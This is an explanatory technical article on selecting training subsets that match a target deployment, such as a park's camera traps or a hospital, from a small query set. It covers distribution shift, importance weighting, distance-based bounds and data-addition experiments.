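# Selecting training data to match a target deployment from a small query set, with and without labels

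## The problem: one deployment, a large training pool and a small query set

Targeted selection chooses training data for a machine-learning model that will be used in one particular setting, such as a hospital, a city or a national park. The available data usually come from many other places. The method uses a small sample from the setting itself to pick the subset of the available data that should produce the best model for that setting.

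Consider an ecologist who wants a species classifier for the camera traps in one park. Camera traps are unattended cameras that take pictures when a warm body moves in front of them. She has labelled images from hundreds of cameras elsewhere, perhaps something like iWildCam, a set of 203,029 images from 323 cameras that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared in *WILDS* to test how well models work at new locations. She could train on all of these images or only some of them. *DataS3* (Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) describes almost this situation for a search for invasive rodents on the Channel Islands, where it is hard to tell by intuition whether images of similar rodents on the mainland would help or add noise, or whether images of quite different animals from the islands would help.

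The choice of training data matters because classifiers often perform worse at new locations. Each camera trap stays in one place, so a classifier can learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. When Koh and colleagues tested a standard classifier in 2020, its macro F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that gives each species equal weight) was 47.0 on unseen images from cameras in its training set and 31.0 on images from new cameras. Newer and broader models still have this problem. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviews 201 camera-trap studies and reports that performance fell by about six to nearly seventy points outside the training data, on metrics that varied by study. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) evaluates BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species, at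 546 camera traps without any local training. Given a list of the species to expect at each camera, the model exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at 162.

### The objective

Call the labelled images from elsewhere the training pool, $T$. The park is the deployment, and $P_Q$ is the distribution of images and species that its cameras produce. The query set, $Q$, is the small sample of park images that the ecologist has in hand. For any subset $S$ of the pool, $\theta(S)$ is the model that results from training on $S$, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta(S), q)$ is its loss on a park example $q$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Hulkund and colleagues, whose benchmark gave the problem the name "dataset subset selection for specialization", state the goal as

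$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq T} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim P_Q}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta(S), q)\right]$$

In words: of all the subsets of the pool, find the one whose model has the lowest expected loss in the park.

This version puts no limit on the size of $S$. Since the pool is a subset of itself, $S^{*}$ can never do worse than the whole pool. A smaller subset may do strictly better if images from elsewhere teach the model patterns that fail in the park, but it may not be possible to find that subset. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for language models but fixes the size of $S$ at a budget of $B$ examples. The best subset of that size can do worse than the whole pool, for example if the budget is 1,000 images out of 200,000.

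The ecologist cannot compute the expectation in the formula, which runs over every picture the park's cameras might take. $Q$ is her only view of $P_Q$. Nayak and colleagues therefore put the average loss over the $M$ query examples in its place:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq T,\; |S| = B} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}(\theta(S), q_j)$$

Anyone with labels for $Q$ could in principle evaluate this objective, but minimising it exactly is infeasible because a pool of 200,000 images has more than $10^{2700}$ subsets of size 1,000, and each would need its own training run.

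Even with unlimited computing, selection would be difficult, because among so many subsets some will do well on a small $Q$ by luck. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, prove a worst-case version of this problem. They construct classification tasks in which a suitable learner does almost perfectly when it trains on all $n$ examples, and almost perfectly on the right subset of fewer than a third of them. Yet for any selection method and any learner, at least one of these tasks leaves an error of order $n/(n+v)$, where $v$ is the number of validation examples that guide the choice. Making that error vanish takes a validation set far larger than the training set, whereas the ecologist's query set is much smaller than the training pool. The theorem does not predict how large the error will be in practice, because the constant in front of $n/(n+v)$ never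 exceeds about 0.00002. It also assumes that the validation and training data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover a park that differs from everywhere else.

Practical methods replace the search with a shortcut. *LESSER* (2026), which presents one for language models, describes the usual steps: turn every pool and query example into a list of numbers, compare the lists, apply a rule that keeps the best-scoring pool examples, and train on those. The list is often an embedding, which a pretrained model computes so that similar examples get similar numbers. For example, two photographs of foxes at night should have embeddings close together.

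Methods also differ in how they train on the chosen data. Full fine-tuning continues training all of a pretrained model's parameters on the new examples. A linear probe leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains small extra matrices alongside them, so it changes the model more than a probe does and less than full fine-tuning does. Hulkund and colleagues ran all three, which is a sensible precaution because a bad subset can damage a model far more when every parameter can change.

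### How the park can differ from the pool

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ the species in it. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images differs between the pool and the park, so $p_T(x) \neq p_Q(x)$, but the distribution of species given an image is the same, so $p_T(y \mid x) = p_Q(y \mid x)$. For example, the park may have denser vegetation or cameras with a different infrared flash, but an image that shows a fox would show one whether it came from the pool or the park.

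Under label shift, the frequency of each species changes but its appearance does not, so $p_T(y) \neq p_Q(y)$ but $p_T(x \mid y) = p_Q(x \mid y)$. For example, the park might have ten times the share of foxes found in the training pool. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) says label shift fits situations where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. An animal similarly causes its photograph, so label shift is a natural first guess for species recognition, although the scenery in the photograph changes too.

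Koh and colleagues treat data as a mixture of domains (for camera traps, each camera is one) and define subpopulation shift as a change in the mixing proportions, with every domain in the test data also present in training. Suppose 2% of the pool comes from wetland cameras and the park is nearly all wetland. The right images are already in the pool, and the ecologist only has to find them. If the pool has no wetland images at all, a setting that Koh and colleagues call domain generalisation, no subset can match $P_Q$, and selection can at best find similar images.

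In real parks, all of this occurs together. Koh and colleagues found that light, camera angle, background, vegetation and colour vary drastically between locations, and that the species vary too.

### What a query set shows, with and without labels

The ecologist can learn from unlabelled park images which inputs occur, including how many are night shots, what the vegetation looks like, and how far from the lens the animals pass. With labels, she also learns which species are present, how often each appears, and the correct answer for each image. She needs labels to compute the loss on $Q$, so without them she cannot evaluate even the approximate objective above or directly check whether selection helped.

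Unlabelled images leave out more than this list suggests. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that, without further assumptions, labelled data from one distribution and unlabelled inputs from another do not determine how inputs and labels are related in the second. In particular, the same data can fit both covariate shift and label shift.

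In an invented example, half the pool's images show foxes and half show jackals. Of the fox images 80% look reddish, and of the jackal images 20% do; the rest look greyish. In the park, 74% of the unlabelled images look reddish. If covariate shift explains the difference, a reddish image is a fox with probability 0.8 and a greyish one with probability 0.2, as in the pool, and foxes make up about 64% of the park's images. If label shift explains it, foxes must make up 90% of the images to produce so many reddish ones, and then even a greyish image is more likely to be a fox (69%) than a jackal. The unlabelled images fit both explanations equally well, but each explanation calls for a different classifier and a different training subset. The right subset is pool images that look like the park's under covariate shift, and nine fox images for every jackal image under label shift. A few dozen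 labelled images from the park would probably show which explanation is correct.

Labels also determine which categories a model can learn to predict. Conservationists in Britain have to tell the native red squirrel from the invasive grey, but *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) points out that DeepFaune, a classifier for European wildlife, reports both as "squirrel". A model trained on labels that coarse can't learn the difference, whichever examples are selected from the pool.

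Labeling takes expert time. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes camera traps that ran in a Colombian dry forest in May 2026 and produced thousands of images. Reviewing them required scarce taxonomic expertise. Much of that work is repetitive. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) reports that Candid Critters, a volunteer project in North Carolina, collected 2.2 million images, 56% of which show white-tailed deer. Its cameras took five photographs per trigger, so 300 consecutive images may record only 60 triggers. A random sample of 300 images avoids the bursts but still has a 37% chance of missing a species that appears in one image out of 300. The camera-trap query sets in the benchmark by Hulkund and colleagues are about that size.

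Embeddings can reduce the labelling work. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) describes a test in which software grouped 12,000 animal photographs by their embeddings, so that a person could label each group in one action. This took an estimated 207 actions, and if each group were labelled with its most common species, 94.6% of the grouped images would have the right label. The estimate doesn't measure the time each action takes, and someone still has to recognise the animal in each group. Hulkund and colleagues therefore see the most to gain from methods that need no query labels.

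### Neighbouring problems

A coreset, in the classical sense, is a small subset that stands in for the whole pool. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) defines the task with almost the same formula as the one above, but takes the expectation over $P$, the distribution the pool came from, instead of $P_Q$. This changes which images are worth keeping. The coreset method k-Center Greedy, for instance, tries to leave no pool image far from a chosen one. It would tend to keep some pictures of deer in deep snow because nothing else resembles them, whether or not it ever snows in the park. Inane and colleagues likewise look for subsets that produce a model close to the one trained on the whole pool. That closeness helps the ecologist only if the model trained on the whole pool already does well in the park.

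Active learning decides which items in a large unlabelled collection to send to an annotator, whereas targeted selection chooses among examples that already have labels. The word "query" can be confusing here, because in active learning it means an item sent to the annotator. An ecologist might use active learning to decide which park images an expert should label and targeted selection to decide which outside images to train on.

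Quality filtering removes examples such as duplicates, garbled text and mislabelled items, and it removes the same examples whatever the deployment. A sharp, correctly labelled photograph of a Thomson's gazelle passes any such filter but may still be useless for a deployment in a park without gazelles. Filtering could even do harm if the park's cameras take grainy pictures and the filter has removed all the grainy ones from the training pool.

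### Three baselines

Training on the whole pool is the default, so the ecologist can compare a selected subset against it to see whether selection is worthwhile. A subset that only matches the whole pool's performance still has some value because it takes less storage and compute, but Hulkund and colleagues prioritize performance in the deployment over reducing the size of the training set.

A method can beat training on the whole pool without having chosen its data well, because a model trained on 5,000 images may also take fewer training steps than one trained on 200,000, or suit different settings. Comparing the method with a random subset of equal size holds the quantity fixed, so any remaining gap comes from the choice of images. If the selected and random subsets both beat the whole pool by the same margin, the selection method deserves no credit. Random subsets are also a stronger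 baseline than they sound. Moser and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in large datasets, where even a random draw covers much of the variety, and note that this advantage tends to fade once a method discards more than about 90% of the data.

If the query set has labels, the ecologist can skip the pool and train on those few hundred park images. Comparing against this query-only baseline tests whether the outside data improve the model once local labels exist. A selection method that uses the labels but produces a worse model than this baseline makes poor use of them. She can also add the query images to the selected subset, which none of the selection methods that Hulkund and colleagues tested did.

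Another candidate is the pretrained model without further training. Nayak and colleagues complain that studies of language models often omit this option. It may be hard to beat for the 161 cameras where BioCLIP 2 already exceeds 90%.

Each of these comparisons needs labelled test images from the park that were not used in the selection. An ecologist with 300 labelled images has to take the test images from those 300, which leaves fewer to guide the selection.

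## Theory: when a subset can beat the whole pool

Suppose the ecologist wants to estimate the average weight of the park's foxes, which is much simpler than classifying species. She has weights from 100 foxes just like the park's and from 900 foxes elsewhere, which are on average $d$ kilograms heavier. Weights within each group have variance 1. Should she average the matching 100 or all 1,000?

### Estimating a mean

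The average of $n$ independent weights has variance $1/n$, so the matching 100 give an expected squared error of 0.01. Averaging all 1,000 cuts the variance to 0.001. But nine-tenths of those weights come from the heavier foxes, which pushes the answer up by $0.9d$, so the expected squared error is

$$0.001 + 0.81\,d^2$$

With $d = 0.3$ this comes to 0.074, more than seven times the error of the matching 100. With $d = 0.05$ it comes to 0.003, less than a third of that error. The two errors are equal near $d = 0.105$.

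For $n$ matching and $m$ outside examples, the break-even bias $d$ satisfies $d^2 = 1/n + 1/m$. When $m$ is large, $d$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the standard error of the matching average. Outside data then help as long as their bias is smaller than this standard error, so the ecologist can tolerate less bias as her own data grow. With ten times as many weights in both groups, the break-even bias drops to 0.033.

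She could also add only some of the outside weights, or use all of them but count them for less.

| Shift $d$ | Matching 100 | All 1,000 | Matching 100 plus the best number of outside weights | Best weighted average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 (all 900) | 0.0027 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0091 | 0.0075 (100 of them) | 0.0053 |
| 0.3 | 0.0100 | 0.0739 | 0.0097 (6 of them) | 0.0090 |

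The weighted average has the lowest error in every row because it only discounts information that a subset discards. But the ecologist needs to know $d$ to set the best weight or the best number, and she would have to estimate it from the same few park weights.

*CTRL Your Shift* (2025) contains a general version of this trade-off for prediction models. It assumes that each source differs from the target through random changes in how common each kind of example is. Pooling again raises the effective sample size but adds error from the mismatch, and this error is larger when the shifted source makes up more of the training data.

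Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, simulated a buyer with a fixed budget who can get examples from a cheap, poorly matched source or a quarter as many from a better one. The cheap source gave lower error at small budgets, but its error levelled off because of its bias, while the error from the expensive source kept falling. They also propose measuring the usefulness of a new source by the squared correlation between two differences, target minus current data and new data minus current data. The value of a source therefore depends on what the buyer already has. In one of their examples, the buyer has nursing-home data and the target is children's hospitals, so data from hospitals of all kinds are valuable because they move the mixture toward the target.

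Zhang and Rothenhäusler's method needs no labels because it assumes that the shift consists of many small, independent, random changes, so that a large change in the inputs indicates a large change in the relation between inputs and labels. Garg and colleagues found that without an extra assumption like this, unlabelled inputs can't reveal how the labels have changed. The assumption may suit a population that has drifted over ten years, but it poorly describes a park that lacks half the species in the pool.

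### Why a classifier need not behave like a mean

The fox average is easy to bias because the same number is used for both groups. If the ecologist instead fits a separate average to each group, the 900 outside weights no longer bias her estimate for the park, but they don't improve it either, so the error goes back to 0.01.

A classifier falls between these two cases. Its input is the image, and images from elsewhere often look different. A flexible model can learn one answer for images that look like the park's and another for the rest, while still using features common to both, such as the shape of a fox. For such a model, 900 badly matched images may do no harm unless something more specific goes wrong.

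Labels from different sources can conflict. If one source labels every red squirrel "squirrel" and another labels the same animals "red squirrel", the model is trained on near-identical images with different labels and can only fit a compromise between them, as with the mean.

A subset can also beat the whole pool when the model has too little capacity or training to fit all of it. A linear probe may be unable to fit both the park and everywhere else. A large network could fit both, but if 2% of the pool comes from wetland cameras, only about 2% of its training will be on wetland images.

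The pool's class frequencies can differ from the deployment's, as when foxes and jackals are equally common in the pool but the park has nine foxes for every jackal. More pool data or a bigger model won't correct this, because the pool's proportions would still be wrong. Dropping jackal images would correct it, but multiplying the model's predicted odds of fox to jackal by nine would also do so without discarding any data.

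Finally, the pool may contain a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the pool but not in the deployment. Examples are the background behind a fixed camera and the link between a hospital and a disease.

### Covariate shift and the density ratio

Under covariate shift the right answer for a given image is the same everywhere, which rules out conflicting labels. The classical result for this case comes from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It concerns the density ratio

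$$w(x) = \frac{p_Q(x)}{p_T(x)}$$

which measures how much more likely an input is in the deployment than in the pool. Importance weighting means multiplying each pool example's loss by $w(x)$ during training. Averaged over the pool, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss averaged over the deployment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_T}\left[w(x)\,\mathcal{L}(x)\right] = \int p_T(x)\,\frac{p_Q(x)}{p_T(x)}\,\mathcal{L}(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_Q}\left[\mathcal{L}(x)\right]$$

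Shimodaira found that whether to use these weights depends on the model. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and answers, then $w(x)$ is the best weight in the limit of large samples. If it is correctly specified, equal weights are best. At moderate sample sizes the best choice lies in between.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation of why a correct model needs no weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and take the negative log-likelihood as the loss. For any input $x$ and any other parameters $\theta$,

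$$\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\left[-\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right) \ge 0$$

The true parameters are at least as good at every single input, so they are also best on average, however the inputs are distributed.

No single setting of a misspecified model's parameters is best everywhere, so improving its fit in one region can worsen it in another. Suppose the right answer is $y = x^2$ and the model is a straight line. The pool's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the deployment's lie between 0.8 and 1. With unlimited data, the line that best fits the whole pool has a root mean square error of about 0.09 in the deployment, while the line fitted only to the pool examples between 0.8 and 1 has an error of about 0.003. A quadratic model would recover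 the curve from either set, and when the answers are noisy it would do so more precisely from the whole pool.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the result for correct models. They proved that plain unweighted training on the pool is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor, among all algorithms and not only among weighting schemes. The excess loss in the deployment shrinks at the rate

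$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(I_Q\, I_T^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The matrix $I_T$ is the Fisher information of the pool, which measures how precisely a typical pool example pins down each parameter, and $I_Q$ is the same for the deployment. What counts is whether the pool teaches the parameters that the deployment relies on, and its images don't have to look like the park's for that.

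When the model is correct, dropping examples can only lose information. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) shows that for correct generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, no subset with equal weights beats the full sample in the large-sample limit.

How far this applies in practice depends on whether real models are correctly specified. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to come close. But they also cite a proof that unweighted training is suboptimal for some nonparametric models, which are among the most flexible. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) noted that systematic theory was lacking for misspecified over-parameterized and nonparametric models. A linear probe on fixed embeddings is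 much closer than a fully fine-tuned network to the straight line in the example, so it should have more to gain from a targeted subset.

To use the density ratio, the ecologist has to estimate it. Estimating the two densities separately is hopeless for images, but a classifier can estimate their ratio directly. She labels every pool image 0 and every query image 1, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If $g(x)$ is the probability it gives that image $x$ came from the query set, Bayes' rule yields

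$$w(x) = \frac{N}{M}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool and $M$ the size of the query set. With 200,000 pool images and 300 query images, an image that gets $g = 0.01$ is about 6.7 times as common in the park as in the pool. The query images need no species labels.

The method breaks down when the classifier separates the park from the pool almost perfectly, which a strong network may do by recognising the cameras' backgrounds. Almost every pool image then gets a ratio near zero, and the few that the classifier mistakes for park images get nearly all the weight. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighted training requires a bounded density ratio, but their guarantee for unweighted training does not.

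Selecting a subset means giving every example a weight of zero or one, and when the ratios are extreme, this is nearly the same as weighting by the ratios themselves. Suppose 2% of a pool of 200,000 images show wetland and 98% of the park's images do. The ratio is 49 for wetland images and about 0.02 for the others. The weighted pool is then equivalent to about 4,200 equally weighted examples, by the standard approximation $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Keeping only the 4,000 wetland images is nearly as useful and takes far less computing. Under label shift, the ratios apply to classes instead. Foxes get a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and jackals $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, which again gives the nine-to-one mixture.

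### Bounds based on distance

Most selection methods skip the density ratio and look for pool examples that lie close to the query examples. The usual theoretical justification involves the Wasserstein distance, $W_1$. If the examples in one set are equal piles of sand at their embeddings, and those in the other set are holes of the same total size, $W_1$ is the least average distance the sand has to travel to fill the holes. In the fox example, the distribution that the pool of 1,000 weights comes from is at a distance of exactly $0.9d$ from the park's, which is also the bias of the pooled average.

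Researchers in domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained on one distribution performs on another, have long proved bounds of the following form: the loss on the target is at most the loss on the source, plus a distance between the two, plus a term for how badly the best single model does on both. Nayak and colleagues apply such a bound twice, from the selected subset to the query set and then from the query set to the test set. With $B$ selected examples, $M$ query examples and $R$ test examples, and with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, they get

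$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\theta(S)) \le W_1(S, Q) + W_1(Q, \text{test}) + \mathcal{L}_S(\theta(S)) + \tilde{\lambda} + \zeta\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{c'}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}, \qquad \zeta = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{B}} + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{M}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $c'$ is any constant below $\sqrt{2}$.

Selection methods try to reduce $W_1(S,Q)$, the distance from the subset to the query set. $W_1(Q,\text{test})$ measures how well the query set represents the deployment. If the ecologist took her 300 images from three cameras near the road, this term stays large whatever she selects. $\mathcal{L}_S(\theta(S))$ is the training error, the loss on the subset after training. It is high when the chosen images have wrong or inconsistent labels. The joint-error term $\tilde{\lambda}$ is small only if some subset of size $B$ would produce a model that does well on the selected, query and test images. It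 is large if the pool contains none of the park's species, or if the same kind of image has one label in the pool and another in the park. The last term is a margin for finite samples.

The training error also changes with $S$, so Nayak and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that minimizing $W_1(S,Q)$ is a principled objective because it is the only term that the choice of $S$ directly affects. They acknowledge that a subset can be close to the query set and still be noisy. In the bound, as in the fox example, adding outside data raises the distance but lowers $1/\sqrt{B}$. Fixing the budget $B$ in advance hides this trade-off, so a method that only minimizes distance at a given budget doesn't help the ecologist decide how large the budget should be.

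The bound is also far too loose to give useful numerical estimates. With 1,000 selected, 300 query and 1,000 test images and $\delta = 0.05$, the finite-sample term alone is about 0.37, on a loss that might range from 0 to 1. The theorem also applies only if the query set contains at least $N_0\,\delta^{-(d'+2)}$ examples, where $N_0$ is an unspecified constant and $d'$ exceeds the dimension of the embeddings. At $\delta = 0.05$, the factor $\delta^{-(d'+2)}$ is more than $10^{15}$ in ten dimensions and more than $10^{10660}$ in the 8,192 dimensions that Nayak and colleagues use for their gradient-based representation.

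Other conditions fail too. The proof treats the subset as an independent random sample, but the selection method chose it for its closeness to the query set. The proof requires a loss of the form $|y - f_\theta(x)|^q$ that is convex and obeys the triangle inequality. Only $q = 1$, absolute error, meets both requirements, whereas classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy. The bound also has no multiplier on the distance, so halving every coordinate of the embeddings would halve $W_1$ without necessarily changing the loss. The bound is most useful as a list of things that can go wrong.

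Their other theorem compares the subset $S_W$ that is closest to the query set with a random subset of the same size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\theta(S_{\text{rnd}})) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\theta(S_W)) \le C\left(C_d\,\Delta\,B^{-1/d} + \Delta\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{2B}} + W_1(T,Q) + W_1(S_W,Q)\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between any two points in the pool, $d$ is now the dimension of the embeddings, and $C$ and $C_d$ are constants. The proof uses a stability result, which states that if two training sets are close in Wasserstein distance, the models trained on them have similar test losses. It then adds up the distances from the random subset to the pool, from the pool to the query set, and from the query set to $S_W$.

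Nayak and colleagues conclude from this that the advantage of selection fades as the budget $B$ grows, with $B^{-1/d}$ as the leading rate. At $d = 8192$, that factor shrinks by less than 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples, and halving it would take a budget about $10^{2466}$ times larger. It therefore can't explain why the measured gap between their selection methods and random sampling narrowed over this range. The $1/\sqrt{B}$ term, which they call lower order, falls by a factor of 4.5 over the same range. They point out that the data may occupy far fewer than 8,192 dimensions. With ten effective dimensions, $B^{-1/d}$ would fall by 26%, but the prediction would then depend on an effective dimension that nobody has measured here.

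The other two terms don't shrink as the budget grows. The distance from the pool to the query set, $W_1(T,Q)$, is the same at every budget, and $W_1(S_W,Q)$ rises towards it as the budget nears the size of the pool and the selector runs out of close examples. When the budget equals the whole pool, selection and random sampling without replacement return the same set, so the true advantage is zero, but the bound is still at least $2C\,W_1(T,Q)$. The bound correctly allows selection to help more when the pool is far from the deployment, but it is only an upper limit on the advantage, so it can't guarantee that selection helps at any budget.

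The stability result also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, so it is bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Neural network losses are not strongly convex. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights comes reasonably close, but $C$ grows as the penalty weakens.

### Subsets that win without any shift

A subset can also beat the whole pool when the pool doesn't differ from the deployment. Suppose all 1,000 fox weights come from the park, but 900 were measured on a good scale and have variance 1, while 100 were measured on a bad scale and have variance 25. The average of all 1,000 has an expected squared error of 0.0034. Dropping the bad scale's 100 weights reduces the error to 0.0011.

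Kolossov and colleagues proved that training on a selected subset can also beat training on everything in least-squares and logistic regression with a misspecified model. Their training and test data come from one distribution, and a weak "surrogate" model, which guesses labels better than chance, helps decide which examples to keep. In the fox example, their condition is that dropping a few measurements helps if the variance of those measurements is more than twice the average. The bad measurements have a variance of 25, well above twice the average of 3.4. Dropping them helps because the remaining examples are all weighted equally. If the ecologist weights every example optimally, extra data never hurt, and the 100 bad measurements even help a little.

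Kolossov and colleagues saw the same effect on real images. They trained logistic regression on embeddings of 34,345 images, and a well-chosen subset gave a lower test error than the full set, even when the surrogate was trained on only 1,472 separate images. With good selection, as little as 40% of the data kept the error close to that of the full set. So a targeted method that beats the whole pool may simply have dropped noisy examples, which would have helped for any deployment, rather than found examples that match the target one.

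Their analysis of linear regression also gives a reason to doubt that training data should be chosen for its closeness to the deployment. Suppose $y = \beta x$ plus noise, with pool inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The inputs farthest from zero are the most informative about the slope, so training on only the outer half of the pool raises the variance of the estimated slope by just 14%. If the deployment's inputs all lie near zero, a method that keeps the closest half of the pool selects the inner half, and the variance is eight times that of the full pool. In this example the model is correct, and the inputs most like the deployment's are the least useful for training.

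*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) takes this further for Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to a single bit. It shows that an efficient learner may be unable to learn a class of functions when trained on the test distribution, yet able to learn it when trained on a different one, so even a pool sampled directly from the deployment is not always the best.

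*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) derives an exact formula for the test error of a linear classifier trained on a pruned dataset. An imperfect labeller provides the training labels, and a pruner selects examples by how close they lie to its own decision boundary. The inputs follow the same distribution in training and testing. The paper also reports simulations of four cases, with plentiful or scarce data and a perfect or poor labeller. Keeping all the data gave the lowest error in three of them. A small set of hard examples, those near the boundary, gave the lowest error only when data were plentiful and the labels perfect. According to their theory, when the labels are poor and the pruner is excellent, it is better to keep the easy examples, whatever fraction of the data is kept.

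Dohmatob and colleagues saw a similar switch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when they trained on labels predicted by a model. Keeping easy examples worked better when the labeling model had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. The whole pool is therefore a sensible default for the ecologist, unless she has many images per species and trusts their labels.

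All of these results use knowledge of the bias, the noise or the true decision boundary to describe a good subset, but the ecologist has only her query set. A converse to the impossibility theorem of Inane and colleagues indicates how many labels would make up for not knowing these. If she could train a model on every subset of size $m$ and compare them all, on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ labelled validation examples would be enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. For a subset of 1,000 images and a tolerance of ten percentage points, that is 100,000 labelled images or more.

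Comparing a few candidates takes far fewer labels. Suppose she has ten models, one trained on the whole pool, one on the wetland cameras, one on the nearest neighbours in embedding space, and so on. By a standard bound, 300 independently sampled labelled images that played no part in the selection are enough to estimate the accuracy of all ten to within ten percentage points, with 95% probability.

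## Experiments that add data one hospital at a time

When the candidate datasets are whole sources, researchers can test each one directly. They train one model on a hospital's own patients and another on those patients plus a second hospital's, then compare the models on the same test patients. Several groups have done this with medical data, where the sources are clearly separate and differ in known ways.

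### Twelve intensive care units

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, used eICU, a database of 200,859 intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals. They trained models to predict 24-hour mortality on data from the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients per hospital. They used three types of model (logistic regression, boosted decision trees and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences) and repeated each experiment 25 times, training more than 28,000 models in total. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

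The first experiment replaced one hospital's training data with another's, which usually lowered the AUC. Training on patients from hospital 199 instead of the hospital's own lowered the AUC by 0.04 at hospital 338 but raised it by 0.06 at hospital 73. Only 1.9% of hospital 73's patients died, compared with 5–10% elsewhere, so its 1,500 training patients would include fewer than 30 deaths. A model may learn more from a hospital with more deaths in its training data.

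They then kept the original patients and added a second hospital's. With logistic regression, adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

Shen and colleagues saw clearer harm when they predicted income from census data. They trained on 4,000 people from South Dakota, then added 12,000 from California. Accuracy on South Dakotans fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of five model types, all except XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. Adding data from Louisiana, which someone choosing by geography would probably not have picked, helped about as much as adding a mixture of states near South Dakota, and nearly as much as adding later data from South Dakota itself.

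### When a new source widens the gap

Shen and colleagues also prove a lemma about when a new source makes the training data less like the test data. Let $\delta$ be an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Suppose the new source $S_k$ contributes $n_k$ examples and brings the training set to $n$. The training set is then at least as far from the test distribution as it was before if

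$$\delta(S_k, \text{test}) - \frac{c\,n}{n_k} \;\ge\; \delta(\text{train}_n, \text{test})$$

The divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its sources' divergences, and $c$ is the difference between the two. It is large when the sources differ from the target in opposite directions, so that their differences cancel out in the mixture.

For example, suppose 50% of the test hospital's patients are surgical, compared with 90% in the current training data. The gap, measured as the difference between these shares, is 0.4. (For two categories, this is an f-divergence called total variation.) Now suppose we add a new hospital with as many patients as the current training data. If all of its patients are surgical, its own gap is 0.5, and the mixture is 95% surgical, with a gap of 0.45. Here $c$ is zero, the condition holds, and the gap widens. If only 20% of its patients are surgical,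 the mixture is 55% surgical, with a gap of 0.05. Here $c$ is 0.3, the condition fails, and the gap narrows.

The lemma is less useful for the hospital experiments because their original data come from the test hospital. The gap starts at zero, so the condition always holds and every other hospital widens the gap, even those that raised the AUC. The lemma doesn't account for the benefit of more examples, so it can't distinguish helpful hospitals from harmful ones.

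### Ranking hospitals by distance

Training a model on every candidate source takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues looked for a distance between hospitals' data that would predict the result. They trained a logistic classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The first score is the classifier's average predicted probability that the training hospital's patients came from that hospital. It is near 0.5 when the hospitals look alike and near 1 when the classifier separates them easily. The second score uses the classifier to estimate the density ratio, then averages its logarithm to estimate the KL divergence. They computed each score from the patients' features alone and again with the outcome (died or survived) included, giving four scores.

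The average-probability score did best. Its correlation with the change in AUC from training on one hospital and testing on another was −0.301 with features alone and −0.300 with outcomes included. Differences in age, sex, race and mortality had no significant correlation with that change.

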